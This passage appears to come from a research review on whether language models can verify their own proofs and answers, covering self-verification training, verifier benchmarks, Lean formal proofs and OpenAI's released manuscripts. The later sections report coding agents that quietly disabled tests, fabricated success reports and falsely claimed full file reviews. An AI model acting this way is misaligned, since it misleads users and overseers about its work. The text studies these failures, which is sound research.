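| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
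| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the easier half, close on the harder half | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's verifier |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Better proofs over up to eight rounds | DeepSeek's verifier |

The contest results came from a long search that ended early only if a proof passed all 64 of the model's own checks. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. These results are strong evidence that a system built around a trained self-judge can find correct proofs. They are less informative about how often the judge accepts incorrect ones, because the system failed to fully solve only four of the 24 problems. Shao and colleagues report that the model typically identified the genuine flaws in its proofs for unsolved problems, which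 is encouraging but covers very few cases.

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's generator was trained to get high scores from DeepSeek's verifier, and the other two models were not. The verifier might therefore score the generator's proofs higher for their style as well as their mathematics.

The eight-round result has the same weakness. For each shortlist problem, the generator ran 32 separate attempts, revising each until it gave itself a perfect score or ran out of rounds. The verifier's average score for the final proofs rose substantially as the limit on rounds increased. The verifier also gave above-average scores to the proofs that the generator scored highest. This is good evidence that the generator learned to predict the verifier's scores. But if both miss the same kind of flaw, a proof could score higher just because revision made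 its flaws harder for them to detect. Expert grades for a sample of the early and late proofs would show whether the proofs really improved.

### Joint rewards for solving and judging

It is easier to train a model to judge its own answers when the problems have known answers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, 2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems and judge their own solutions in a single reinforcement learning process. They found that external reward models, which score answers, were of little help in choosing among answers from a model specially trained for reasoning. They attribute this to differences between that model's solutions and the ones the reward models were built to score. An outside checker may therefore judge the solver's work poorly, even though it may not share the solver's mistakes.

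In RISE, the method that Liu and colleagues propose in *Trust, But Verify*, the model solves a problem and then critiques its solution in response to a separate prompt, and training rewards both. The extra responses lengthen training. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) saves time by having the model write its solution and verdict in one response. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took 244 GPU hours, compared with 384 for RISE. In FABSVer, a correct solution earns a reward of 1 if the model's verdict is correct and 0.5 if it is wrong. An incorrect solution earns 0.25 if the model flags it and 0 if it doesn't.

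These reward values make it even easier than in DeepSeek's scheme for a model to gain by judging a doubtful answer correct. If the answer has probability q of being correct, the verdict "correct" has an expected reward of q. The verdict "incorrect" has an expected reward of 0.5q + 0.25(1 − q), or 0.25 + 0.25q. So "correct" has the higher expected reward whenever q is above one third.

Early in training, the FABSVer models called nearly everything correct. Pan and colleagues explain that this strategy earned more reward as the models got better at solving problems. The models learned to identify their errors only when that improvement slowed.

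The table compares the 7-billion-parameter FABSVer model with the same base model trained only on answer rewards. The last column shows the higher of the two scores FABSVer would have got by always outputting "correct" or always outputting "incorrect".

| Benchmark | Answer rewards only: answers right | Answer rewards only: verdicts right | FABSVer: answers right | FABSVer: verdicts right | Best fixed verdict |
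|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.5% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | 41.6% | 41.0% | 70.1% | 59.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.1% | 21.7% | 13.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 51.3% | 56.5% | 53.1% | 76.9% | 53.1% |
| Minerva | 34.2% | 37.3% | 35.4% | 47.5% | 64.6% |

On every benchmark, the model trained with answer rewards only has a share of right verdicts close to its share of right answers, as one would expect if it approves almost everything. On the AIME, it must have accepted at least 75% of its wrong answers, unless many of its verdicts were unreadable and counted as errors. FABSVer accepted at most 17% of its wrong answers. This large difference supports the view that rewarding answers alone doesn't teach a model to reject its own mistakes.

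This lower false acceptance rate doesn't make the accepted answers trustworthy, though. FABSVer solved so few AIME problems that at most half of the answers it accepted can have been correct, compared with at least 87% on MATH-500. On Minerva, its verdicts were worse than always saying "incorrect", so its training on mathematics problems apparently didn't transfer to a set with so much physics.

*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan, describes the only very large model among these joint designs, with 560 billion parameters. When the model's problem-solving stopped improving during training, the team had it start judging its own recent attempts, with an emphasis on hard cases. To discourage shortcuts, they also tied the effect of the judgements to the quality of the attempts. The team says that this sped up training and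 led to better solutions, but gives no measured comparison, so it is hard to know how much the self-judging contributed.

### Learning to critique from a reference solution

A known answer can show that a solution is wrong, but not where it goes wrong, so DeepSeek needed experts to rate critiques. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) replaces the experts with a copy of the model that sees a reference solution. The copy can then look for the flaw by comparing the two solutions.

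The verifier writes its verdict and feedback without the reference. At each token it writes, training moves its probabilities towards those of its teacher, the better-informed copy. Training also rewards correct verdicts.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the effect of training the verifier, using Qwen3-8B to both generate and check solutions to problems it rarely or never solved. The model could revise each solution up to 20 times, stopping when the verifier accepted it. On mathematics problems that the model solved in fewer than one in five attempts, training the verifier raised final accuracy from 20.6% to 27.4%. On problems it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, accuracy roughly doubled to 5.5%. The gains in science were larger, from 11.4% to 42.4% on the hard questions and from 2.1% to 21% on the hardest.

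The trained system also beat Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size, on every set. This result is less impressive because the trained system had up to 20 rounds of checking and revision, while Qwen3-32B had a single attempt.

The improvement came from both better verdicts and better critiques. To isolate the effect of the critiques, the researchers supplied true verdicts and varied only the feedback. On the hard mathematics problems, the untrained model's feedback added 5.2 points over saying only that the solution appeared to be incorrect, and the trained model's feedback added another 3.2. Training that rewarded only correct verdicts, without the teacher, had helped only marginally, so such rewards may not be enough to teach a model to explain errors.

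Wu and Raghunathan also tried something like DeepSeek's meta-verification, with GPT-5.2 grading the feedback, and found little effect. This suggests that simply asking a strong model to grade critiques isn't enough to get DeepSeek's results. It isn't a fair test of DeepSeek's method, though, because GPT-5.2 had no special training on expert ratings of critiques, and the models and tasks were different.

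They then trained the generator inside the loop, where it received feedback and earned a reward if its final answer was correct. This improved even its first attempts, before any feedback. Accuracy on the hard problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, although the generator had already stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. Most of this improvement seems to have come from practice at revising. When the generator gave itself feedback instead, with no reference solution used at any stage, its first-attempt accuracy across both sets of problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% using the trained verifier. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% with self-feedback.

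### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" hides how sure the model is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses 0.01.

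If an answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest when the model's stated probability q equals p, where the reward averages p². So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being right.

This doesn't work with every way of scoring forecasts. If the penalty were the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct would earn at most 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1.

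Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model sometimes lacked evidence. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 with answer rewards alone and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On mathematics, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On six other kinds of questions, the HotpotQA models had larger gaps, at 0.46 with answer rewards alone and 0.21 with the new reward.

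The stated confidence was much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, compared with 0.50 after training on answer rewards alone. The model trained on answer rewards alone also assigned probabilities to the words of its answer, and their average had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.72. Those probabilities therefore already contained useful information about the model's errors that its stated confidence lacked. The new reward seems mainly to have taught the model to express such information on an accurate scale.

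*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models' stated confidences cluster on the same few values for right and wrong answers, even after training with this reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a possible cause. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values the model produces, so a model that almost always outputs 95% will rarely be rewarded for outputting 30%.

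### Where the correct labels come from

None of these methods needs an answer key once the model is in use, but nearly all of them need correct labels during training.

| Method | What training rewards besides the solution | Source of the correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2, early rounds of training | Score and critique | Experts, and verifiers trained on their grades |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, last two rounds | Score and critique | The system's own repeated analyses |
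| Zhang and colleagues, RISE and FABSVer | Verdict | Known final answers |
| Wu and Raghunathan | Verdict and critique | Known answers and reference solutions |
| Damani and colleagues | Stated confidence | Known final answers |

Chen and colleagues also used known answers to label solutions for the copies they trained only as judges. *RL-ARC* (2026), a newer method, gets its labels the same way and uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as at the end. LongCat's description of its verification phase doesn't specify where the labels came from. Most of these methods therefore rely on an outside check during training instead of during use.

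DeepSeek went further by gradually replacing its experts. As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took people longer to find. DeepSeek therefore automated the labelling of new proofs:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. If an analysis reports a flaw, several rounds of meta-verification check it, and the analysis counts only if a majority confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the label.
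4. If no analysis finds a flaw that survives this check, the proof gets a label of 1.
5. DeepSeek discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

This process can produce better labels than the verifier's usual verdicts because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. If a single analysis has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it. Training on the resulting label can teach the verifier to find such flaws more often. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgements but don't give a rate of agreement.

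If a proof has a flaw that the verifier never finds, sixteen analyses are no better than one. The proof gets a label of 1, and the verifier learns to accept similar proofs. The labels also still depend on people indirectly, because the verifier and the meta-verifier learned what to look for from experts' scores. DeepSeek has shown that a system can continue for two rounds without new human labels, but not that it could have started without them or could continue indefinitely.

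Labeling mistakes measurably reduced the benefit of training in at least one other setting. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trained models on their own programs after filtering them with automatic checks. If 80% of the programs that passed were correct, for example, training kept about 80% of the improvement that a perfect filter would have given. In the main experiment, which had only 25 test tasks, a lenient filter eliminated the gain. Proofs may behave differently, but the result is a reason to want figures on how accurate DeepSeek's automatic labels were.

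*Self-Verified Distillation* comes closest to removing the outside check. Its questions come without answers. The model repeatedly checks whether each solution fits the question, whether its facts and logic hold, and whether it is correct, and trains only on solutions that pass every check. Training Qwen3-4B on unfiltered solutions made it worse at coding, while training on the filtered ones made it better.

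Even this method involved some outside labels. The researchers chose which version of each model to keep by testing versions on benchmarks with known answers. Qwen3 had also already been trained to reason, probably with answer keys. The strictest filter helped only when the model wrote enough solutions per question, because otherwise too few passed.

None of these experiments tested whether a model trained with an answer key to judge its own answers could then use its own judgments, instead of a key, to train on unlabelled problems. Liu et al. and Pan et al. both propose this for their own models but leave it for future work.

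## Repeated self-checks on proofs without an answer key

When a model proves something new, there is no known solution to compare its proof with. The model can still check the proof several times and accept it only if it passes every check, since one check may catch a flaw that another missed. DeepSeek also used repeated checks to label its training proofs. Repeating the check helps less if the model keeps missing the same flaws.

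### What extra checks can achieve

Suppose a single check accepts 50% of flawed proofs and 95% of correct ones. If the checks are independent, all n accept a flawed proof with probability 0.5ⁿ and a correct one with probability 0.95ⁿ. With eight checks, about 0.4% of flawed proofs pass them all, but so do only about 66% of correct ones.

Checks by one model are unlikely to be independent. Suppose 10% of flawed proofs fool every check, perhaps because the model believes the false step. The false acceptance rate then can't fall below 10%, whatever n is. If each of the other flawed proofs passes a single check with probability r, then

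false acceptance rate after n checks = 0.1 + 0.9·rⁿ

Setting r to 0.444 keeps the rate for a single check at 50%. The last column of the table also assumes that 40% of the proofs are correct.

| Checks | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted, independent checks | Flawed proofs accepted, 10% fool every check | Share correct among accepted, 10% fool every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 50% | 56% |
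| 2 | 90% | 25% | 28% | 68% |
| 4 | 81% | 6% | 14% | 80% |
| 8 | 66% | 0.4% | 10% | 81% |
| 64 | 4% | almost 0 | 10% | 20% |

With 64 checks, an accepted proof is less likely to be correct than one that nobody checked, because nearly all the correct proofs have failed at least one check, while the flawed proofs whose errors every check misses remain. This example is pessimistic because false alarms are probably also not independent. A model that finds nothing wrong with a clear proof will usually find nothing the next time. If false alarms were independent, each check would have to pass a correct proof about 98.9% of the time for the proof to have an even chance of passing all 64.

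### DeepSeek's 64 checks per proof

DeepSeekMath-V2 used this rule when searching for contest solutions. As Shao and colleagues describe it, the model first writes 64 proofs of a problem and analyses each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each separately with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report a flaw. It then writes a new proof from each pair. The search continues for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 analyses. A full search could produce more than 8,000 proofs and over half a million analyses of a single problem.

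Experts judged 20 of the contest problems fully solved, and the proofs for all 20 had passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues report no proof that passed every check and then failed expert review. But even if all 20 proofs that passed were correct, the error rate among such proofs could be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence).

A search this long also creates many chances for a flawed proof to pass every check. If one flawed proof in 1,000 passed all 64 checks, and the proofs were independent, a full search on a problem the model couldn't solve would almost certainly produce one that passed. The proofs are not independent, since many are revisions of earlier ones. Still, it is encouraging that the model generally recognised its failures after such a search.

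Special training may not be necessary for contest problems. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), an earlier system that repeatedly verified and refined proofs solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved the same number.

### Judging university-level proofs

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark with far more expert-graded proofs. It includes 888 proofs by language models, on problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. The researchers first had Intern-S2-Preview, an open model with 35 billion parameters, judge candidate proofs several times. They discarded proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones on which the model's verdicts varied.

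Experts with PhD-level training then read each proof to the end. They recorded the first fatal error, one that breaks the whole argument, and any smaller, fixable errors before it. They could see language models' assessments but were told not to trust them. A proof counts as fully correct only if it has neither kind of error.

One proof in the set is meant to show that the circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. It correctly shows that a shortest curve must have the same curvature everywhere, and so must be a circle. But it never proves that a shortest curve exists, which the expert marked as a fatal error. The expert also recorded a fixable sign error in an earlier step.

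The benchmark's "Rough" scores consider only the verdict and ignore the reasons for it. Rough F1 combines the share of correct proofs accepted (TPR) with the share of flawed proofs rejected (TNR, which is one minus the false acceptance rate):

Rough F1 = 2 · TPR · TNR / (TPR + TNR)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A verifier that approves everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 50.

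| Verifier | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Rough F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 26.7% | 21.1% | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 74.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 73.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.9% | 19.2% | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 8.5% | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 64.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 55.0 |
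| Intern-S2-Preview | 61.3% | 4.8% | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 54.4 |

Most of these models accept flawed proofs more often than they reject correct ones. GPT-5.5 has the best score, but judging by its error counts, only about three-quarters of the proofs it accepted were correct. The models would probably err less often on ordinary proofs, because the researchers chose proofs that were hard to judge. Some of the "flawed" proofs may also contain only small, fixable errors.

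A second, stricter score gives at most half credit for a rejection that misses the proof's fatal error. On flawed proofs, GPT-5.5's score falls from 73.3 to 55.1, so its correct rejections earned about three-quarters of full credit on average. No model's overall strict score was above 65.1.

Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 models wrote and judged proofs on 31 doctoral-level problems. The better provers were generally better at rejecting flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but they also tended to reject more correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception to the first pattern, ranking second to GPT-5.5 at writing undergraduate-level proofs but accepting more flawed proofs than any other model in the table.

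Kong and colleagues also argue that GPT-5.5 misses kinds of errors it rarely makes. Only 2 of the 94 failed proofs it wrote had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, compared with 25 of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted. But the accepted proofs came from various models, some of which may make structural errors much more often. Testing the claim would require knowing what share of the structural errors GPT-5.5 missed.

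The scores combine results on proofs from many models, so they don't measure how well each model judges its own proofs. Self-checks may well be less accurate, given the evidence that similar models share errors.

### Eight passes by a trained verifier

Kong and colleagues trained a verifier from Intern-S2-Preview, using about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 flawed proofs that other models had repaired. Once trained, the verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. On 94 proofs held out of training, this verifier had a Rough F1 of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.

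The table compares the measured effect of the eight readings with what independent readings would have done.

| | One reading | Eight readings, measured | Eight readings, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs accepted | 23.0% | 15.0% | under 0.001% |
| Correct proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19% |

The verifier's eight readings of each proof mostly reached the same verdict. Fifteen percent of flawed proofs passed all eight, about two-thirds as many as passed a single reading. But the agreement helped with correct proofs. Requiring them to pass all eight readings lowered their acceptance rate by only two percentage points, while independent readings would have lowered it by more than 60.

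The extra readings raised Rough F1 by three points. Adding the repaired proofs to the training data had raised it by almost 13, from 66.4 to 79.1, because the earlier version had been trained mostly on flawed proofs and rejected too many correct ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the fall in false acceptances from 23% to 15% amounts to perhaps four proofs.

This verifier's prompt also included a reference solution, which a model working on an open problem would not have. The 15% is therefore probably optimistic for a model without one. The reference solution may also explain part of the verifier's lead over GPT-5.5.

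### Erdős problems and other research questions

Google DeepMind tested self-checking on open problems with Aletheia, an agent based on Gemini Deep Think that runs a generator, a verifier and a reviser in a loop. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 run on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's verifier accepted 212 answers, and human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them.

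| Human verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not what Erdős meant to ask | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the accepted answers were wrong, but the verifier's false acceptance rate may not have been especially high. If all 488 answers it held back were flawed, it accepted 137 of 625 flawed answers, or 22%. That is lower than GPT-5.5's rate on AdvancedMathBench, though the problems were very different. On the same assumption, only about 9% of all Aletheia's answers were technically correct, so with a false acceptance rate of 22%, the accepted answers included about twice as many flawed ones as correct ones. For 99% of the accepted answers to be correct, the rate would have had to be about 0.1%.

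A verifier's approval becomes less trustworthy as problems get harder, even if its error rates stay the same, because correct answers become rarer. They are rarest on open problems, where self-checking would be most useful.

The human verdicts were not perfect either. Most of the mathematicians who graded the first round were not specialists in the relevant areas, and they worked quickly to narrow down the candidates. Five mathematicians graded one of the best solutions, which relied on "standard comparison theorems" without spelling them out. Four accepted it and one did not, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

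A later system did much better. *QED* (2026) describes a set of agents that worked on 18 research projects, with a verifier based on GPT-5.5. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields accepted all 17. In this case, a language model was strict enough for research mathematics, but 17 correct proofs out of 17 are still consistent with a long-run error rate of up to about 16%. The verifier accepted only 8% of the candidates, whereas Aletheia's verifier accepted 30% of answers. A strict verifier may also reject good proofs, which matters less if the generator can keep trying.

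Aletheia solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. OpenAI also attempted all ten with an internal model. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, far more than experts could quickly review. The manuscripts were grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Many had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results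 without a Lean version could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

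These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the share that contain errors is unknown because nobody could have read most of them carefully in a day. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

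Review is slow partly because some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow a paper on one of his favourite problems. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and the reply described the result as "a serious hallucination". That verdict is hard to use because a model can report flaws that don't exist as well as miss real ones, so someone would still have to find out whether the proof or the criticism was wrong.

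The release also includes little evidence of how well the model checks its own work. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company did not publish the prompts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much checking the agent did. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. If OpenAI included the model's verdicts on those attempts, mathematicians could see how often the model recognised its failures.

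OpenAI involved outside experts more closely when it announced further results on October 26. One was a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI posted the proof with a Lean version, and three leading complexity theorists agreed to examine it, according to Inc. Russia. Two of them had helped formulate the hypothesis. OpenAI withheld another proof, a 1,147-page one in quantum physics, while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said its members would like to be convinced that the proof is correct before they release it, Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

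### What a Lean proof guarantees

A Lean proof spells out every step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Barring a bug in the kernel, a proof that passes establishes the formal statement, even if it came from an unreliable source. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini Deep Think wrote a proof, Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, and the kernel checked the result, providing a guarantee that neither model could give.

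The guarantee has some conditions that are easy to check. An author can add an axiom that might be false or might assume the result. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, "sorry". Using "sorry" produces a warning, and Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, so a careful user will find both problems.

Checking that the formal statement matches what its author meant is harder. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. One way to write this is that for every number N, there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. If the author leaves out "greater than N", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every N. Lean would then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Definitions can contain similar mistakes, so someone has to read both the statement and the definitions, which is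 usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

Aletheia's results suggest that this problem is common. Fifty of its 63 technically correct answers solved a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Lean would have accepted formal proofs of those answers. One question was wrong even though the database had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős, because Erdős had misstated it there. Aletheia correctly solved the misstated version. Feng and colleagues conclude that an expert still has to decide whether a formal proof addresses the intended question.

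The Lean proof can also differ from the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times. If so, the result is sound, but Lean's kernel never checked the paper's argument.

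Lean also can't yet check every result, because mathematicians have formalised only a tiny part of the research literature. If a proof relies on a recent theorem, someone may have to formalise that theorem first. The lack of a Lean version therefore isn't evidence that a proof is wrong.

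## Self-checking outside mathematics and puzzles

Much of the work people give to language models, such as reviewing code or designing an experiment, has no answer key. RLVR depends on problems that a program can score, so the checking it teaches may not carry over to this work. A direct test would be to train a model only on problems with exact answers and measure its checking on other tasks before and after training. In the results closest to such a test so far, FABSVer's verdicts were worse than giving the same verdict every time on a physics-heavy set, and self-checking helped little on factual questions. Other evidence comes from finished models on open-ended tasks.

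### Rewriting items that broke the rules

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models for new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In one well-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. A valid new item needed a tempting wrong answer, a single correct one, clear wording and simple mathematics, and it couldn't copy an item already in the test. In half the sessions, the models had to invent items, and in the other half they had to find existing trick questions from other sources.

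In each session, a model had to write four items. Three language models judged them, and an item failed if any judge found a fault. The model that wrote the failed items then explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice for itself and tried to write replacements.

The last column of the table shows the expected success rate if the advice had no effect and each replacement was as likely to be valid as a first attempt. If first attempts succeed at rate p, this is p + (1 − p)·p.

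| Task | Valid at first | Valid after the retry | Expected from a second try alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent items | 17% | 28% | 31% |
| Find existing trick questions | 29% | 60% | 49% |
| Both | 23% | 44% | 41% |

When the models had to invent items, a second try alone could explain the whole gain. Knowing which items had failed may have helped more when the models searched for existing questions, because it ruled some out. Retrying without advice worked about as well as retrying with keywords or instructions, though retrying with written explanations worked slightly better.

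Of the replacements that failed, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as before, but a few faults were so common that chance alone would have given 74.7%. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a riddle about spreading lily pads and wrongly wrote that it wasn't in the test. After the item failed, the model proposed the riddle again with the same justification.

The five reasoning models gained no more than the other three. The scores for individual models give an average gain of about 22 points for both groups. (The paper's formal test reports gains of only 4 points for reasoning models and 11 for the others, which don't match those scores.)

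This experiment provides more evidence about how well models revise their work than about how well they judge it, because outside judges told the models which items had failed. The judges were also fallible, with an agreement with human raters of 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All eight models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Three reasons for a wrong "done"

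A coding agent is a language model that works through a software task by reading files, editing them and running commands. It usually ends the task itself by reporting that the work is done. If the report is wrong, the agent may not have looked for faults, may have looked and missed one, or may have found one and reported success anyway. Better checking can help in the first two cases, but not when the agent's reasoning already mentions the fault, because the problem is then the honesty of the report.

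*AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents had to build or improve other agents, gives examples of agents that didn't check their work. Six reports on newly built agents contained claims that the record contradicted. In four of the six, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, includes an exchange that looks more like a missed fault. A user asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that it had reviewed everything and that all ten items were in place. The user then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column that the new code needed.

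The best evidence that some agents knowingly reported false success is their own reasoning. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that an analysis of the model's internal activity also found "knowing fabrication".

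It is often hard to tell whether a model missed a fault in its work or concealed it. *Why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more on agentic tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as those about software that doesn't exist. A general habit of producing plausible text could explain both, without any intention to deceive. The correlation could also reflect the priorities of the companies that trained the models.

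### How often agents claim work they haven't done

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five file-review tasks, including a security audit and a review of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A program counted a file as opened if the record of the run showed that the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of opened files.

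Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. The table shows six of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention a gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
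| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

The researchers had also planted defects in the files, which makes it possible to estimate how often agents missed a defect because they hadn't looked at the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. Together with the total number of misses, these rates imply that agents hadn't seen all the relevant lines for about four in five of the defects they missed.

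The false claims about coverage are harder to classify. The agent had access to a record of which files it had opened, so it could have checked the claim before making it. But the researchers deliberately measured only whether the claim was true, so the result doesn't show whether the agent ignored the record or knowingly misreported it.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

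Studies of real coding sessions report lower figures, but they also measure different things. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from such sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. One researcher compared each report with the record of the session, and another verified the labels. The 37% includes reports with errors such as a wrong count, so it isn't the share of tasks that agents wrongly called finished. Transluce counted only severe misrepresentations of success and found them in about 2% of 8,600 sessions.

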